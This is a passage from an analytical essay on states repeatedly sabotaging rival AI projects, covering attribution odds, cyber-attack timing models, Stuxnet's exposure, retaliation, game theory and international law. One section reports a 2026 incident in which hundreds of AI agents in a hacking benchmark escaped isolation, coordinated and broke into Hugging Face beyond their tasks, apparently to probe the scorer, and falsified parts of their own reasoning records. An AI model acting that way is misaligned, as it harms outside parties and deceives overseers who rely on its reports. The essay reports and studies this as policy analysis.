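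A victim that has found one attack will search harder for others. If the chance of exposure is 2% for the first attack and rises by one percentage point with each later attack, the total risk reaches 49% after ten attacks. At a constant 2%, it would take more than 30 attacks to reach the same total.

Weak clues from many attacks can add up, so the victim may not need one attack that gives the culprit away. If the victim initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its main rival is responsible, and each attack leaves a clue that is twice as likely if the rival did it, the probability rises to 89% after five attacks. This works only if the clues are independent, which they would not be if an attacker planted the same false clue five times to frame someone else. But few governments could run a long campaign against a frontier lab, and fewer would want to, so the real culprit would be a suspect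 from the start.

### When to use a cyber resource

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled the attacker's side of this problem. They use "resource" for any means of exploiting a weakness in a particular target's computers. An attacker who uses a resource may lose it, because the target may notice and fix the weakness. But the target may also fix the weakness while the attacker waits. The model has three main ingredients:

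- Stealth, *S*, is the probability that the resource will still work in the next period if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence, *P*, is the probability that it will still work in the next period if the attacker holds it back.
- The stakes, *s*, are how much is at issue at the moment. The attacker knows today's stakes and how often high and low stakes occur, but can't tell when the next high ones will come.

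The attacker chooses a threshold, *T*, and uses the resource only when the stakes reach it. *G(T)* is the average gain from each use under that policy, and *w* is a discount for gains that arrive later, which Axelrod and Iliev set at 0.9 per year. The value of the resource, *V*, is then:

*V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV*

The first half of the equation covers the periods in which the attacker strikes, collects the gain and keeps the resource with probability *S*. The other half covers the periods in which it waits and keeps the resource with probability *P*. Solving for *V* gives:

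*V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]*

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes set each year by the roll of a six-sided die. If persistence is 80% and stealth is 40%, an attacker who waits for a 3 or higher strikes in two years out of three and gains 4.5 per strike on average, so the resource is worth 3 / 0.52, or 5.77. For an attacker who strikes every year, it is worth 3.5 / 0.64, or 5.47. The table gives more of their results, all with stealth at half of persistence.

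| Policy | Persistence 10% | Persistence 80% | Persistence 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike every year | 3.66 | 5.47 | 6.36 |
| Wait for a 3 or higher | 3.19 | 5.77 | 7.50 |
| Wait for a 4 or higher | 2.68 | 5.43 | 7.69 |
| Wait for a 6 | 1.09 | 2.94 | 5.71 |

An attacker does best to use a resource at once if it will soon stop working anyway, and to save it for high stakes if it would last a long time unused but would probably be lost once used.

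### Attacking on a schedule

An attacker that has to strike every time the rival recovers can't wait for higher stakes, so it must follow the policy in the table's top row. With perfect persistence, that policy makes the resource worth 17% less than the best policy would. The loss is greater when rare events matter far more than ordinary ones. If the six levels of stakes are instead worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, striking every year is worth about 19, and waiting for one of the top two levels is worth 32.

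The stakes in AI may well be this uneven. A state that fears an intelligence recursion would most want a working attack in the weeks when its rival was about to hand AI research to AI systems. If it had been striking every three weeks since the year before, it might have no working attacks left. Axelrod and Iliev do recommend using a resource as soon as possible and for as long as possible when the stakes are constant, so striking every three weeks makes sense for a state that considers every week of its rival's progress equally dangerous.

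The state would still need a large supply of resources. On a fixed schedule, a resource with stealth S lasts an average of 1 / (1 − S) attacks. With 50% stealth, each resource would last two attacks, so 35 attacks would use up about 18 resources. With 80% stealth, they would use up about seven. Axelrod and Iliev expect stealth to be lower against a vigilant target, and a lab that had just lost three weeks of training would be very vigilant.

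Half the software flaws an attacker stockpiles for a two-year campaign might be useless by the second year. This risk used to look fairly small. Axelrod and Iliev cite research in which other people independently rediscovered only 3–5% of the flaws in two web browsers over three years. But they also expected flaws to stay usable for less time as more effort went into finding them, and AI has greatly increased that effort.

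A schedule also encourages haste. Axelrod and Iliev describe an Iranian attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco that reached 30,000 workstations. Mistakes in the malware suggested that Iran had prepared it in a hurry, and the company noticed the attack promptly and cleaned up within four days.

Axelrod and Iliev take their example of a resource used too early from trade. In September 2010 China halted exports of rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler. Japan released him within three days, but then it and other countries invested in other suppliers. Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China had wasted a powerful means of coercion on a minor dispute. That conclusion was too strong, since China's rare-earth controls caused alarm again in 2025, but the target of a successful attack does usually try to prevent another.

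### How Stuxnet came to light

Stuxnet fits the model quite well. It relied on four previously unknown software flaws and would have stopped working as planned if someone had fixed them, so Axelrod and Iliev think it had low persistence. But its designers had taken great care to hide it from the operators at Natanz. In the model, this combination of low persistence, good stealth and high stakes favours immediate use, and Stuxnet was apparently used immediately.

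According to Axelrod and Iliev, the malware stayed hidden for 17 months. Then it accidentally spread beyond its target, and a small antivirus company in Belarus identified it in June 2010. Axelrod and Iliev suspect that the attackers gave too little weight to the consequences of an escape because they didn't expect one.

The discovery led researchers to other operations. In 2011 they found Duqu, a spying program built on the same software platform as Stuxnet. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, called it "Tilded" because the platform's developers liked filenames beginning with a tilde and the letter d. In May 2012 Kaspersky found Flame, a much larger spying toolkit, during an investigation prompted by the UN's telecommunications agency, according to TechSmart. Flame looked entirely different from Stuxnet and Duqu, and Kaspersky at first thought it was a separate project with no shared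 code, as Dark Reading's *Researchers say Flame predates Stuxnet and shares some source code* recounts.

Kaspersky changed its mind two weeks later. Its researchers had found an early piece of Flame in their database, where it had sat ignored since 2010, according to TechCentral.ie's *Flame and Stuxnet linked by shared module*. On Securelist, the company's research site, they explained that the piece was so similar to a module in the 2009 version of Stuxnet that Kaspersky's automatic system had filed it as Stuxnet. Stuxnet's developers had removed the module from later versions (Zetter, 2012, *Researchers Connect Flame to US-Israel Stuxnet Attack*), but they couldn't remove it from the copies other people had already collected.

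Kaspersky's *Resource 207* concludes that separate teams developed Stuxnet and Flame independently but shared source code at least once, which was enough to link the two. A state could run its attacks on an AI lab through several teams with different tools and still have them all exposed by one shortcut in the first year. The chance of exposure also keeps growing after an attack is over, because investigators can re-examine old files using what they have learned since.

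The shared code linked the operations to each other, but it didn't show which government was responsible. Most people became confident that it was the United States and Israel after officials talked to journalists, and a long campaign would involve many more people who might talk. Attackers can also plant misleading evidence in their code, as the Russian hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics did to implicate North Korea.

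### Sabotage that looks like bad luck

Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage of AI training would be hard to detect. The outcome of a training run is hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so a lab whose model performs worse than expected may never suspect an attack. They don't estimate how much sabotage would go unnoticed for this reason.

A single attack could plausibly pass for an ordinary failure. Suppose one in ten of a lab's large training runs fails for unknown reasons. In ten runs, the chance of at least one such failure is 65%, so one would not seem strange. The chance of five or more is about one in 600, and a lab that had five would start to look for a culprit.

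An attacker could try to hide among smaller, more common faults. One step on Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder is to make a rival's chips fail more often. But Meta lost less than five and a half days of computing in total to the 419 interruptions in its Llama 3 training. If an attacker had caused 5% more interruptions, Meta probably wouldn't have noticed, but it would have lost only about six more hours. An attack that sets a rival back three weeks has to cause something that rarely happens by accident, so it stands out.

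Sabotage that quietly makes a model worse is harder to detect, because nobody knows exactly how good the model should have been, but developers can estimate this fairly well. In arguing for controls on chips, Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. If performance is that predictable, a lab will notice when its models keep falling short.

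MAIM also makes it harder for the attacker to stay anonymous. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates needlessly. This makes sense for deterrence, but a state that has announced which projects it will sabotage is unlikely to escape suspicion when those projects start to fail.

### Ordinary faults blamed on a rival

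A lab can also suspect a state that has done nothing. Suppose a lab has 20 serious failures in a year, two of them caused by sabotage, and its investigators correctly classify 90% of the sabotage and 90% of the accidents. On average, they will identify 1.8 acts of sabotage and mistake 1.8 accidents for sabotage, so half of their accusations will be wrong.

As sabotage becomes rarer, accusations of it are more likely to be wrong, but a victim of several attacks may keep suspecting sabotage for years. An attacker that had secretly ended its campaign against an AI lab could therefore be blamed for an accident, such as a burst pipe in the lab's cooling system.

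### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that investigators can identify the right attacker and still misjudge its intent. OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, on a benchmark of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, published by METR), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack the company, and they recognised that doing so was outside their assigned tasks.

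On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in and carried out many thousands of actions. The company didn't know which model was behind it. Neither did OpenAI, which contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached its data. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began. The agents' files included stolen credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced.

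The motive was harder to establish than the culprit. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in to get the benchmark's solutions. A month later, after studying about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked. These records weren't fully reliable either, because the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of those examined. Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own investigation thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

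Suppose the agents had broken into a Chinese lab instead. Chinese investigators could have correctly traced the intrusion to OpenAI but wrongly concluded that the American government had ordered it. If China had complained on 16 July, the American government could have denied everything in good faith and then had to retract the denial within the week. OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out what had happened quickly because they compared evidence, which rival states would be reluctant to do.

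A real saboteur could exploit this confusion by blaming a runaway agent. That might work once or twice, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have had such incidents. But the excuse wouldn't explain why agents kept attacking the same country's training runs each time those runs restarted.

Hugging Face also used AI to detect the break-in and to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. This gives some support to the suggestion in *Against racing to AGI* that better monitoring could make covert sabotage less and less feasible. A careful state would probably leave less evidence than the 700 agents did, but it might have to work much more slowly.

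### Knowing whether an attack worked

To time its next attack, the attacker also has to know how badly the last one hurt the rival and when the rival will recover. If it waits too long, the rival gets several weeks of uninterrupted work, but if it strikes while the rival's project is still down, it wastes a resource and risks exposure for no gain.

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that the United States and China can observe each other well enough for MAIM to work. States can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms, which are much harder to see. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a model that had cost far less to develop than its American competitors. Arnold also expects progress to come in rapid spurts and be spread across many labs and sites. The spying needed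 to track this progress could itself raise tensions, because a spy who can monitor a rival's research can also steal it.

Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a dash to superintelligence and sabotage it. He also worries that the United States might miss a new kind of model and do nothing. He adds that a state might spread false information to make itself look less advanced than it is. A victim of sabotage would have reason to do this, since exaggerating the damage could persuade the attacker to wait.

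Spying on the results adds to the risk of exposure. If the attacker had to break in again after each of 35 attacks to check the results, and each of these break-ins carried the same 2% risk as an attack, the chance of at least one exposure would rise from 51% to 76%. The rival's improved security would keep out spies as well as saboteurs. Barnett and Scher note that mutual sabotage requires security strong enough to keep AI from non-state actors but weak enough for states to see and sabotage each other's projects. Each attack gives the rival a reason to tighten its security beyond that level.

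Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also cite projections in which a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice. In their view, the threat of sabotage would encourage states to accept transparency, such as checks on chip locations and inspections of data centres by AI systems.

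A state that never sabotages anyone still has to guess how far along its rivals are, but a saboteur needs to know more than that and needs updates every few weeks. Inspections could provide this information if the rival allowed them, but Iran responded to attacks on its nuclear programme by shutting inspectors out. Even if sabotage can deter without attribution, that does not make the attacker any safer from exposure.

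## Retaliation and escalation

A government that believes it knows who sabotaged its AI project may respond before it has proof. If a lab's main training run has failed three times in ten weeks, the lab's owners and the public will press the government to act on a strong suspicion.

### What the target can do

The simplest response to sabotage is to retaliate in kind. If China disrupted an American training run, the United States could disrupt a Chinese one, which would look proportionate and be easy to justify at home. But an attacker who is behind in AI has less to lose. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the think tank RAND, suggests in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a state losing the race might be quite willing to accept damage to its own AI development in exchange for greater damage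 to its rival's. He thinks that to deter such an attacker, the target would probably have to threaten more than its AI sector.

The target could retaliate against something other than AI, such as banks, ports or the power grid, and it may already have access to those systems. American agencies warned in February 2024 that Chinese state hackers had got into American energy, water and transport networks, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. Such an attack can hurt a state with a small AI industry as badly as any other. But most of the victims would have had nothing to do with the sabotage, and the government behind the sabotage might treat the retaliation as a fresh attack that needs its own response.

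Sanctions are slower and less dangerous. After Russian hackers interfered in the 2016 election, the United States expelled 35 Russian officials and imposed sanctions on Russian intelligence agencies. But the United States and China have already used some of their strongest economic measures against each other. The United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so it has less left to withhold.

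Military force is the rarest response to cyber sabotage. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire. Bombing a nuclear power over a failed training run would be a far bigger step. Mueller thinks nuclear arsenals may do much to discourage large-scale attacks on AI infrastructure. He is also certain that some attacks are too small or ambiguous to risk a nuclear response, though neither side can be sure beforehand where that threshold lies. A saboteur who attacks every three weeks for two years has to keep every attack below that threshold.

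### Why a campaign invites retaliation

After a single decisive strike, retaliation might satisfy the public or warn other states, but it can't restore the lost project. During a campaign, retaliation might prevent the next attack, so the target has much more to gain from it.

Suppose each attack delays the target by three weeks, and retaliating would set it back the equivalent of six weeks because the attacker would hit back. Suppose also that retaliation has a 10% chance of ending the campaign. If 34 attacks are still to come, they will delay the target by 102 weeks, so a 10% chance of stopping them saves about ten weeks on average and the target should retaliate. If only ten are left, the same chance saves three weeks on average, and the target does better not to retaliate. The break-even point is 20 attacks.

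In this example, the target has the most reason to retaliate near the start, when the attacker has the most attacks left. A fixed end date therefore gives the target less reason to retaliate, but only if it believes the date, and it would have little reason to trust a saboteur about that.

A series of attacks also gives the target time to prepare. A state hit by one surprise attack has to improvise and may hold back because it has no good option ready. By the fifth attack, it could have moved some of its training elsewhere, briefed its allies, chosen which sanctions to impose and gained access to the attacker's networks. Time can also make escalation less likely, because anger fades and investigators can correct a wrong accusation, but each new attack would renew the anger.

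If the target does not respond to an attack, the attacker learns that attacks of that size go unpunished and may try a larger one. The target can foresee this, so it might respond harshly to a minor attack to prevent a major one. That response could surprise the attacker, especially if the target had ignored earlier attacks only because it took them for accidents.

### How often cyberattacks have escalated

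Most of the evidence on past cyberattacks is reassuring. In 2019, Sarah Kreps, a contributor to the RAND collection, and Jacquelyn Schneider published a survey experiment on how Americans would want to respond to cyber, conventional and nuclear attacks on the United States that had comparable effects. People were markedly less willing to support retaliation with force for cyberattacks. Kreps and Schneider concluded that there is a "firebreak" between cyberattacks and other kinds, a line that people are reluctant to cross.

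This helps explain why a government might get away with ignoring a cyberattack. But the respondents were members of the public, who don't decide whether to go to war. They were also judging a single imagined attack, and might feel differently about repeated attacks.

In their 2023 book *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, Erica and Shawn Lonergan explain why cyber operations are poor tools for escalation. An attacker needs secret access that takes a long time to prepare, so a government that wants to retaliate hard within days often can't do so with a cyberattack. The effects also tend to be limited and hard to predict. Secrecy helps both sides avoid escalating, since a victim that hasn't publicly blamed anyone doesn't have to respond publicly. The Lonergans test this theory on case studies of the United States and its main rivals, and of international crises in which states used cyber operations.

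Some scholars argue that cyber operations can help to calm a crisis, and events in June 2019 fit this view well. Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump approved air strikes but called them off at the last moment. The United States reportedly hacked Iranian military computers instead. Iran didn't respond to the hacking with force, and the crisis passed.

Even a very destructive attack may lead only to economic and legal penalties. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine around the world, disrupted major Western companies and caused damage that the White House later put at about $10 billion. The United States and its allies took eight months to blame Russia publicly, and they responded with sanctions and criminal charges.

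The reasons for restraint apply less to a campaign against an AI project. An attacker who wants to halt the project can't keep the effects limited, and the target will find each new attack harder to ignore. A low risk per attack also adds up. If each attack had a 1% chance of leading to a military clash, 35 attacks would have a 30% chance of causing at least one. To keep the total below 5%, the risk per attack would have to be below about 0.15%.

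The historical record can't show that the risk of a military clash is so low. Even if researchers had examined 300 comparable cyberattacks and found that none led to a clash, that would still be compatible with a true risk of up to about 1% per attack. There are far fewer than 300 comparable cases, because hardly any past cyberattack tried to stop something the victim considered vital.

### Iran's reprisals

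The cyber sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme is one of the few such cases, and Iran did retaliate. According to charges the US Justice Department published in 2016, hackers working for Iran's Revolutionary Guards began flooding American banks' websites with traffic in December 2011. The attacks were sporadic at first and became almost weekly from September 2012. By mid-2013 they had hit 46 companies, mostly banks, on at least 176 days. At times they locked hundreds of thousands of customers out of their accounts, and the companies spent tens of millions of dollars on their defences.

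Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco in August 2012, a few months after malware had wiped computers at Iran's own oil ministry. A leaked internal document from the US National Security Agency, dated April 2013, suggested that Iran had learned from the attack on its oil industry. It also cited intelligence that the attacks on the banks were retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear programme.

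Sanctions may have motivated Iran's attacks as much as Stuxnet did. The United States and Europe tightened their sanctions on Iranian banks and oil in the same period, so banks and an oil company were fitting targets if Iran wanted to retaliate in kind. Either way, Iran attacked companies, one of them in a third country, rather than a nuclear plant.

Iran's reprisals were a large-scale nuisance, and neither side went to war over them. This supports the Lonergans' view that cyberattacks seldom escalate, but it also shows that a state under repeated sabotage may start its own campaign. Iran began its attacks on the banks about 18 months after researchers exposed Stuxnet. A state with better hackers, or one that had already gained access to its targets' networks, could respond much sooner.

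### When the stakes are higher

A state might be far less restrained if it thought its survival was at risk. Delaney argues that a state far enough ahead in AI could keep its rivals behind by interfering with their AI development. A Chinese leader who believed this might see even a modest American cyberattack on Chinese AI as the start of permanent subjugation.

James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks such fears are exaggerated. He argues that even a state with AGI couldn't safely invade a country with a well-protected nuclear arsenal, because it couldn't destroy all the country's weapons in a first strike or reliably stop them in flight. A nuclear state could also respond to a coercive threat by raising the risk of nuclear war. If Fearon is right, losing the race would be painful but survivable, and neither side should risk a war over it.

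Mueller stresses that leaders could attack because they believe, even wrongly, that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. He also considers that China might not want to attack. It might be content to let American companies reach AGI first and then copy them, and sabotage would destroy what it hoped to steal.

Some evidence suggests that leaders don't yet see the competition as a matter of survival. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, also of RAND, notes that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, with no approaching moment of strategic defeat. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would force a rival to choose between attack and submission. This is somewhat reassuring, but a saboteur could create such a moment by attacking, because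 the target might reasonably infer that its rival expected the project to succeed.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also conclude that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms. They set out a framework of the variables that make such a war more or less likely and apply it to three scenarios. They find that war to preserve a monopoly on AGI seems more likely than war to prevent one.

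That finding is somewhat at odds with the usual account of MAIM, in which the state that is behind attacks the leader. A state that already has AGI might attack to keep its rivals from catching up, and it would have better tools for doing so. However, Burdette and Demelash are assessing war, and a government that would never start one might still approve a cyberattack. Their low estimate of the probability of war also may not apply if states have already been sabotaging each other for two years.

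### The hair-trigger objection

In March 2025, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned in the best-known critique of MAIM that it could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They argued that neither side could reliably tell when the other's AI was becoming dangerous, so each would watch the other with near-paranoia, and a misreading could start a war.

Mazarr later summarised their other objections. Neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat to do so isn't credible. There is no obvious threshold at which to attack. The threat might also encourage racing, since a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could prevent the attack.

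The argument about hundreds of targets is strongest against a plan to destroy a country's AI industry all at once. A state that wanted only a delay could attack one project at a time. But it would have to decide when to launch each attack, with the same poor information every time. The rival would have to guess every few weeks whether the latest failure was sabotage, and whether something worse was coming.

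Hendrycks and Khoja, defending MAIM, reply that military hackers routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. On this view, a state that prepares to attack a data centre isn't doing anything very unusual. Even if so, a lab that finds foreign malware in its systems can't easily tell whether the intruder is there to watch, to prepare for a distant crisis or to attack tomorrow. If it has already suffered two attacks, it will probably assume that a third is imminent.

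There is also good reason to doubt that war could break out by accident, despite what the phrase "hair-trigger" suggests. Mueller considers the historical evidence strong that wars don't start that way. Leaders choose to fight, and when they do, they usually avoid knowingly taking large risks. Repeated sabotage would be more likely to lead to war through a series of deliberate decisions, each seeming reasonable after the last attack. Mueller also warns that a small war can grow into a big one, and that something even smaller can lead to a small war.

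### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller groups the ways a state can discourage attacks on its AI development into denial, punishment and reassurance. A state can combine all three.

**Denial** means making an attack unlikely to succeed. A state can guard its data centres, hide them, spread its work across several sites and keep spare capacity, but it has to pay for most of this before any attack. An AI industry also has many weak points, so protecting some may achieve little if the attacker can choose another.

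Denial has a further weakness against cyberattacks. Mueller points out that it deters only if the attacker loses something by trying, because an attacker with little to lose will try even with little chance of success. Some attacks on AI would be very cheap, so a good defence could reduce the damage without reducing the number of attempts. But once a state has paid for a defence, it keeps working against later attacks, which makes it better value against a campaign than against a single strike. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) base an alternative to restricting a rival's progress on this kind of resilience.

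A state can also try to prevent attacks by striking the attacker's capabilities first. Mueller includes this under the same strategy, though he warns that it could trigger a major war. In a campaign, the target would obviously be tempted to do this, since it would know that another attack was coming and might know which unit would carry it out.

Punishment means threatening enough harm in return that an attack isn't worthwhile. The threat has to be believable, which is difficult if carrying it out would hurt the state that made it. A government can make its threat more credible by drawing a clear red line, but the attacker may then do everything short of crossing it. Leaders also dislike committing themselves, and both American and Russian leaders have failed to carry out such threats in the past decade.

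Deniable attacks are the hardest to punish. A threat of retaliation does little to deter an attacker that expects to remain hidden. Mueller adds that an attacker may have to accept doing less damage to keep an attack small enough to conceal. RAND runs exercises in which players act as senior American officials and recommend a response to a massive cyberattack that is hard to attribute.

Repeated attacks make a deniable attacker easier to punish because the evidence against it grows. But the target suffers more attacks while it waits for better evidence, and if it retaliates early, it risks hitting the wrong country or failing to persuade its allies that it hit the right one.

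**Reassurance** means making peace more attractive than attack. A state might share technology, let its rival see more of its work, or even leave its AI infrastructure vulnerable so that the rival knows it could intervene later. Mueller regards this approach as ambitious for the United States and China at present. Reputations change slowly, and people tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions.

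Denial, punishment and reassurance can conflict. A state can't fully protect its data centres while leaving them open to attack as a gesture of goodwill. Sharing technology may reduce a rival's suspicion but also improve its ability to attack. A campaign of sabotage would push the target towards denial and punishment, because its government would look weak at home if it offered reassurance to a country that was still attacking it.

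### Sabotage as a repeated game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, supports two apparently opposite conclusions about repetition. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither defected. In the model, the two countries' economies grow fastest if they cooperate, but if the game is played only once, the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

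The table illustrates the structure with hypothetical numbers that aren't Root's. In each cell, the first number is the United States' payoff and the second is China's.

| | China refrains | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China refrains, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by sabotaging and 3 by refraining. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by sabotaging and 1 by refraining. The United States should therefore sabotage in either case, and so should China. Each then gets 2, but each would have got 3 if both had refrained.

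Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes, and powerful new weapons that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each makes competition and instability worse.

Textbooks usually teach that repetition can help. Suppose both countries refrain from sabotage for as long as the other does, but respond to any attack by sabotaging forever, a strategy known as a "grim trigger". Let *d* be how much a country values the next round compared with the present one. Refraining forever is worth 3 / (1 − d). Attacking now and suffering mutual sabotage afterwards is worth 4 + 2d / (1 − d). Refraining is at least as good when:

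*3 / (1 − d) ≥ 4 + 2d / (1 − d), which means d ≥ 0.5*

Two countries can keep the peace if each values the next round at least half as much as the present one. A country that launched a surprise attack would gain one point but lose one point in every later round.

Both answers can be right because the hopeful one depends on assumptions that may not hold in an AI race. One is that the players don't know which round is the last. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) explains that if they do know, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, since nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

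AGI complicates this because it could end the game without warning. Abraham and colleagues model two countries that choose in each round between a cautious pace and an accelerated one. Their model concerns racing, not sabotage, but it shows how the approach of AGI affects cooperation. In the version where each country picks one policy and keeps it until AGI arrives, mutual caution is stable if:

*[(1 − p) / p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F*

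Here *p* is the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round. The first country to build it gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A cautious country facing an accelerating one has a chance *x* of being first, and *c* is the harm both suffer if someone builds AGI recklessly. In the rounds before AGI, a country gets *C* if both are cautious and *F* if it accelerates alone.

Suppose the prize for being first, A − B, is worth 80, x is 0.3 and c is 10. The second bracket is then 0.2 × 80 − 10, or 6. If caution earns one point more per round than accelerating alone, the two countries can cooperate only while the left side is no more than 1. When AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the left side is about 0.67 and they can cooperate. At 20% it is 1.5, and cooperation breaks down. Cooperation therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, which is also when a state would most want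 to sabotage its rival.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a grim trigger, which makes cooperation easier if AGI is still far off. But they note that punishment works only if a country can tell that its rival has broken the agreement. Sabotage is hard to detect, and accidents can look like it. If there were a 2% chance each month that one side mistook an accident for an attack, cooperation under a grim trigger would have only a 62% chance of lasting two years, even if nobody attacked. Real governments would probably be more forgiving, but that would also make them easier to exploit.

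Retaliation can deter sabotage only if the victim will still be able to punish the attacker later. In the standard repeated game, every round offers the same choices and rewards. In an AI race, progress and damage carry over, so a successful attack might leave the victim too far behind to respond. If the attacker then gains a decisive weapon, the threat of future punishment disappears. Repeated rounds give a state many chances to make such an attack, which gives its rival reason to strike first.

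Even when all the assumptions hold, the textbook result shows only that cooperation is possible. If each country expects the other to sabotage it in every round, each still does best by sabotaging in return, and a campaign already under way leads both to expect this.

In both models, the prospects for cooperation improve when the countries share a danger. Root finds that cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. In Abraham and colleagues' one-round game, if the harm *c* is larger than the expected gain from racing, neither country wants to accelerate as long as the other is cautious. But mutual acceleration is also stable, so each country has to trust the other to hold back. A government whose data centres have just failed for the third time is unlikely to have that trust, even if it fears superintelligence as much as the saboteur does.

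## Law and legitimacy

When a government discovers repeated sabotage in its AI labs, its options for responding under international law depend on how much damage each attack does and on whether the attacks count together. Its allies will want to know those options before they help.

### What a single attack breaches

The easiest rule to break is sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over its own territory and the computers in it. France counts any cyberattack by a state on French systems as a breach, according to *National position of France (2019)*, from a collection of such statements kept by the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre. By that standard, sabotage of a French AI lab would be unlawful even if it delayed nothing. Britain took a different view in 2018, when its attorney general said he wasn't persuaded that sovereignty created a separate rule for cyber operations. But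 so many states now take a position like France's that, according to Lawfare, it is increasingly hard to call it anything other than the emerging rule. Austria's 2024 position extends the rule to industrial cyber espionage.

A second rule, non-intervention, forbids a state from coercing another over matters that are the other's to decide, such as its economic policy. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, apply it to hypothetical American sabotage of China's AI training data in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They think the sabotage may be coercive if the United States means to dictate what China does, while a carefully limited operation might break no rule. That defence is weaker for a campaign than for a single attack, because after 35 attacks, each timed to China's recovery from the last, the United States could hardly deny that it was trying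 to make China stop.

The UN Charter also bans the use of force. France judges a cyberattack mainly by whether its effects resemble those of conventional weapons, so malware that destroyed a building full of chips would probably count as force. Corn and Jensen doubt that corrupting data would. Stopping a training run for three weeks without breaking anything is harder to classify, because France doesn't rule out that an attack could be a use of force even if it does no physical damage. It would consider who the attackers were, how far they intruded and what they intended, and it gives the example of breaking into military systems to weaken French defences. A government that treats its leading AI lab as part of its defences could make a similar argument.

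A state can't always respond with force to a use of force. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an "armed attack", and the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that only the gravest uses of force qualify as one. For a cyberattack to qualify, France would look for substantial loss of life, or considerable physical or economic damage. It is reluctant to include attacks with limited or reversible effects, and the effects of sabotage are fairly reversible if the lab can reload a checkpoint and carry on. CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, a legal analysis of an imaginary attack on a power grid, treats a lack of destruction as a strong reason not to call something an armed attack.

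The United States has consistently argued that any illegal use of force permits self-defence, a position that CCDCOE's *Self-defence* calls an outlier. If American hackers destroyed Chinese chips, China could cite this position to claim a right to respond with force after the first attack.

### Adding up small attacks

Under the accumulation-of-events doctrine, also known by the German term *Nadelstichtaktik* ("pinprick tactics"), a series of attacks can together amount to an armed attack even if none does so alone. An attacker that keeps each act of sabotage below the armed-attack threshold may therefore still cross it over the course of a campaign.

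The ICJ has considered the idea several times without settling it. In *Nicaragua*, it knew too little about certain cross-border raids to decide whether they amounted, "singly or collectively", to an armed attack. It examined a series of incidents more closely in *Oil Platforms*. In October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six crew members. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms three days later. It told the Court that the missile strike was the latest in a series of Iranian attacks, which included laying mines that hit two ships and firing on American helicopters.

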